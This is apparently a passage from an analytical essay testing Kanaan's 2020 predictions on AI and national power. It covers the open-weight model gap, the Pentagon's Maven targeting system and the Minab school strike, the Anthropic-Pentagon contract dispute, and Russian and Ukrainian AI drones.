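The comparison with Sputnik doesn't fit well either. In 1957 the Soviet Union was ahead, and the United States needed 119 days to launch its own satellite. R1 was behind, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that a closed model had reached the same level 130 days earlier. Americans were surprised that China was so close at so low a price.

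Kanaan's statement that America had not yet had its Sputnik moment still held after DeepSeek released R1. He told VentureBeat that the shock would have to be "something in the digital sphere", and R1 fit that description, but Sputnik mattered to him because of the national effort that followed. American companies were already spending enormous sums on AI before R1. By the summer, Washington was letting Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, which it is unlikely to have done if it saw R1 as another Sputnik.

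### The gap in late 2026

Raschka, who writes about machine learning, puts the best Chinese open-weight model about three months behind closed models. He counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index that combines many general tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Fable 5.2 had since raised the top score to 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

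The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published on 16 October 2026, reports Epoch AI's result from tests of hacking skill. The result is based on a different Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, because Kimi K3.1 Pro was not yet out. Since the two figures differ in subject, model and date, the difference between them doesn't measure how much harder hacking is for Chinese models.

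Other measurements make that explanation even less certain. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 matched a US model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 in cybersecurity, putting it closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

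The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, deliberately or not, so public tests may understate the lag. All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released.

The gap between open and closed models is not quite the same as the gap between China and the United States, because Chinese companies have closed models too. Including these did not change the comparison in the spring of 2026. On Epoch AI's general index, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150, slightly below the 152 of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6.

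China can be only months behind with a tenth of the compute because catching up takes less compute than leading. A developer who knows that a method works can skip many failed experiments. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, which is called distillation. The shortage of compute probably matters more after training, when a company has to serve millions of customers or run large numbers of agents.

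A model that is months behind can still be used to do damage. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached Firefox users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download such a model, including governments that could not have built one. Kanaan's loop does not describe this kind of export, because customers who run a Chinese model on their own computers need not send any data back to China.

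## Military adoption: from Project Maven to the Iran war

A lead in AI adds to a country's military power only if its armed forces use it, and Kanaan thought they no longer had a choice. He writes that after Putin's remark of September 2017, it "quickly became unacceptable to slow-walk AI efforts", and "rollouts have become requisite". He makes this claim about governments and industries everywhere, but the Pentagon is a fair place to check it because he worked there and knew it best.

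### How fast the Pentagon moved

Project Maven supports Kanaan's view. The Pentagon set it up in April 2017, and by December intelligence units were trying its software on drone video from the Middle East. The journalist Katrina Manson said in an interview with the Carnegie Endowment that the project's chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, chose computer vision because he wanted a project that could demonstrate the future of war.

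Most of the Pentagon adopted AI more slowly. In 2018 the Pentagon founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to spread AI through the armed forces. The new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) absorbed the centre in 2022.

Meanwhile, Maven became a targeting system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. In February 2024, American forces used it to help find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. Anthropic's Claude was added late that year, and commanders can now ask for lists of, say, radar stations or senior officers, ranked by importance.

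Maven was worth using even though it was worse than people at identifying targets. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps could identify a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, or under 30 per cent in snow. Researchers at Georgetown University found in the same year that about 20 people in that corps, using Maven, could match a targeting cell that had needed some 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

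Staff outside targeting had to wait longer for AI. The Air Force released its own experimental chatbot, NIPRGPT, in June 2024, but the Army blocked it from Army networks the next spring over data security concerns. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial language models to all of its roughly three million people. About 1.1 million had used it at least once by February. The AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026 required the department to make new models available within 30 days of public release, and a GenAI.mil Task Force followed in May.

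The January strategy is the closest match to what Kanaan described, but it came more than five years after the book. His claim was partly right, since one programme was under that pressure in 2017, but the Pentagon as a whole was not yet under it when he wrote.

### One strike, step by step

In his interviews, Kanaan said machines should observe and orient, while people should decide and act. OODA Loop's interviewer agreed, except in cases where people have decided that a machine may act. American policy is closer to the interviewer's view. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to decide on every shot.

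Suppose US forces are looking for an enemy radar station. The steps below combine Klare's account of Maven with descriptions of the targeting process from Defense One (2026) and Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

1. **Observe.** Satellites and drones photograph the area, and other sensors pick up the radar's signal. Maven puts it all on one map.
2. **Orient.** Maven marks the site as a possible target and ranks it against others. Analysts confirm what it is and check it against "no strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Maven also proposes a unit and a weapon for the attack.
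3. **Decide.** A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of a strike would be, and the commander approves or rejects it.
4. **Act.** The unit fires. Maven reviews the damage reports and produces a new list of targets, and the loop starts again.

Maven's proposal of a unit and a weapon is already partly a decision, so this only resembles Kanaan's division of labour. The commander chooses among options that the system has prepared, and can approve one with a click. Kanaan told VentureBeat that AI was mostly "more like illuminating a pattern you didn't see" than automating a strike. That described Maven well in 2017, but by 2026 the system did a large part of the work between seeing a target and hitting it.

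AI has sped up the delivery of intelligence, including the kind of warning that Kanaan's own hyperspectral mission gave to convoys. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, written by a serving Air Force officer and published by The Washington Institute.

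### Iran and the school at Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. By the White House's count, US forces had struck more than 13,000 after 38 days. The first day's strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds. That rate gives an idea of how much there was to check, but it doesn't measure the time available for each decision, because many people worked in parallel and planners had listed many of the targets long before the war.

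On that first day a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ somewhat. President Trump blamed Iran without offering evidence. A day later the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, ProPublica reported. A UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was an American war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

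It is well supported, then, that the United States hit the school. Why it did so is less certain, because the explanations come from press reports that rely largely on unnamed officials:

- US Central Command, which ran the campaign, made the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a preliminary finding that Futurism relays from the New York Times.
- An analyst had noticed years earlier that the site had changed, but the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this from the Los Angeles Times.
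- Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. This is in a Chinese summary of American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).
- Maven recommended the site as a target, according to a Bloomberg report that EconoTimes cites.

Palantir's spokesperson answered that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. If Palantir's answer and the allegation about Central Command are both accurate, staff were counting on a check that Palantir did not consider its job.

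Many officials call the strike a human failure, and Albergotti makes that case in detail. The compound was a "deliberate" target, from a list the military had built over decades. People failed to notice new walls and a separate entrance in satellite photographs, and missed public information about the school. Reviewers checking the targets in the last day or two before a strike could have asked for computer vision to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did. On this account, more AI might have saved the children, since even an internet search would have turned up the school. Such disasters can also happen without AI, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people.

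Albergotti wrote in March, and later allegations about Maven weaken his conclusion that AI had nothing to do with it. There was still human error, because the intelligence was out of date before any software processed it, and people ignored or never saw the warnings. But people also decide how far to trust a machine, and the same people can be at fault for those errors and for trusting it too much.

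A commander who makes the final decision can still depend on the machine. The target file shows a location, a label such as "military compound" and a proposed weapon. The commander can refuse, but if the label is wrong, the error may not be visible in the file. Someone has to check other sources, such as older photographs or another agency's database. People have less time to check when files arrive faster, and less reason to check when the system is usually right. Researchers call this habit of trusting the machine automation bias. In Minab, the missing fact was in another database, so the power to refuse offered no protection unless someone checked there.

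In another incident, in the spring of 2026, the error began with the AI. An analyst at a special operations command used AI to work out what a ship from China was carrying, and the AI wrongly answered that the cargo included components for a nuclear weapon. Walker (2026), in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China*, relays CNN's account that the analyst put the claim in a report, and that the military sent up aircraft and was preparing to board the ship before anyone found the mistake. People wrote the report and gave the orders, as in Kanaan's division of labour, but that arrangement nearly failed because they were relying on false information.

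Kanaan recommended this practice rather than predicting it, and the Pentagon seems to have followed it formally. But he said little about what people need to decide well. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Kanaan had named accountability as what democracies do best. In this case, a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the investigation in April, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent, but by late November the Pentagon had published no findings.

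The war also tests whether a lead in AI turns into power. By July the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and the Strait of Hormuz was almost entirely closed. Maven could find many targets, but it could not predict whether hitting them would end the war. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

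### The companies that said no

Kanaan calls the two Silicon Valley agreements in his opening scene "crucial proof" that the long cooperation between government and industry could be expected to continue. Google was the Pentagon's best-known AI partner, but in June 2018, nine months after that scene, it said it would not renew its Maven contract, because thousands of its employees had signed a letter of protest. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Google had made these decisions before Kanaan's book came out in 2020.

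The companies later returned to military work, however. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons and argued, much as Kanaan does, that democracies should lead in AI. That July, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. When GenAI.mil opened, its first model was Google's.

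The Pentagon then fell out with Anthropic, which allowed national security uses of Claude but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the sequence of events from the court's opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept those terms, and on 26 February Anthropic refused. On 28 February the United States went to war with Iran, with Claude in use inside Maven. Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

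The Pentagon argued that it could not rely on a model in military operations if its maker had built in restrictions and was still disputing the contract. Anthropic said the government was punishing it for its views. Kanaan's position in 2020 partly supports both sides. He wanted people to make the decisions, which is roughly what Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare protects. But he also told VentureBeat that the law of armed conflict and existing rules on human oversight still applied to AI, and a Pentagon lawyer could use that to argue that requiring uses to be "lawful" is a sufficient limit.

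The courts have disagreed too, in two cases about parallel designations. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled against the government in one of them. She found that it wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no real basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in the other case. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Because the designations are separate, the appeals ruling did not overturn Lin's.

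On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September decision stands until the court acts.

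Kanaan's expectation partly held. The Pentagon has more AI companies working for it than in 2017, and it quickly found replacements for Anthropic, including OpenAI. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reported that in June the government defended one of Musk's data centres in court by saying it had used his AI for strikes on Iran.

But the terms of the partnership have changed since 2018, when Google could leave Maven without the government trying to shut it out of military work. Kanaan presented the American partnership as an alternative to China's state direction, and the two differ less if the government treats a company as a security risk for refusing. They still differ, because Anthropic could sue the Pentagon and win in one court.

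### Russia's weapons

Kanaan told VentureBeat that Russia would use AI weapons "to always level the playing field", though he wasn't sure that AI would make the weapons better. Russia has tried to do this. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service described the V2U, a Russian attack drone that can search for and select targets without a pilot. It finds its way by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the ground, which helps where jamming blocks satellite navigation. Its computer is a small Nvidia module, which is much easier to smuggle than data-centre chips.

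But Ukraine does the same, and as the smaller country it has a larger disadvantage to make up. Its drone makers sell modules that keep a drone on its target for the last few hundred metres after jamming has cut off the pilot. One of Russia's most effective answers to jamming in 2025 was to control drones through a fibre-optic cable, which requires no AI and leaves no radio signal to jam. The machines still make mistakes. In Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer sees in Minab a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare. Kanaan was right that Russia would put AI into its weapons, but the evidence from Ukraine does not show that this has levelled the field in Russia's favour.
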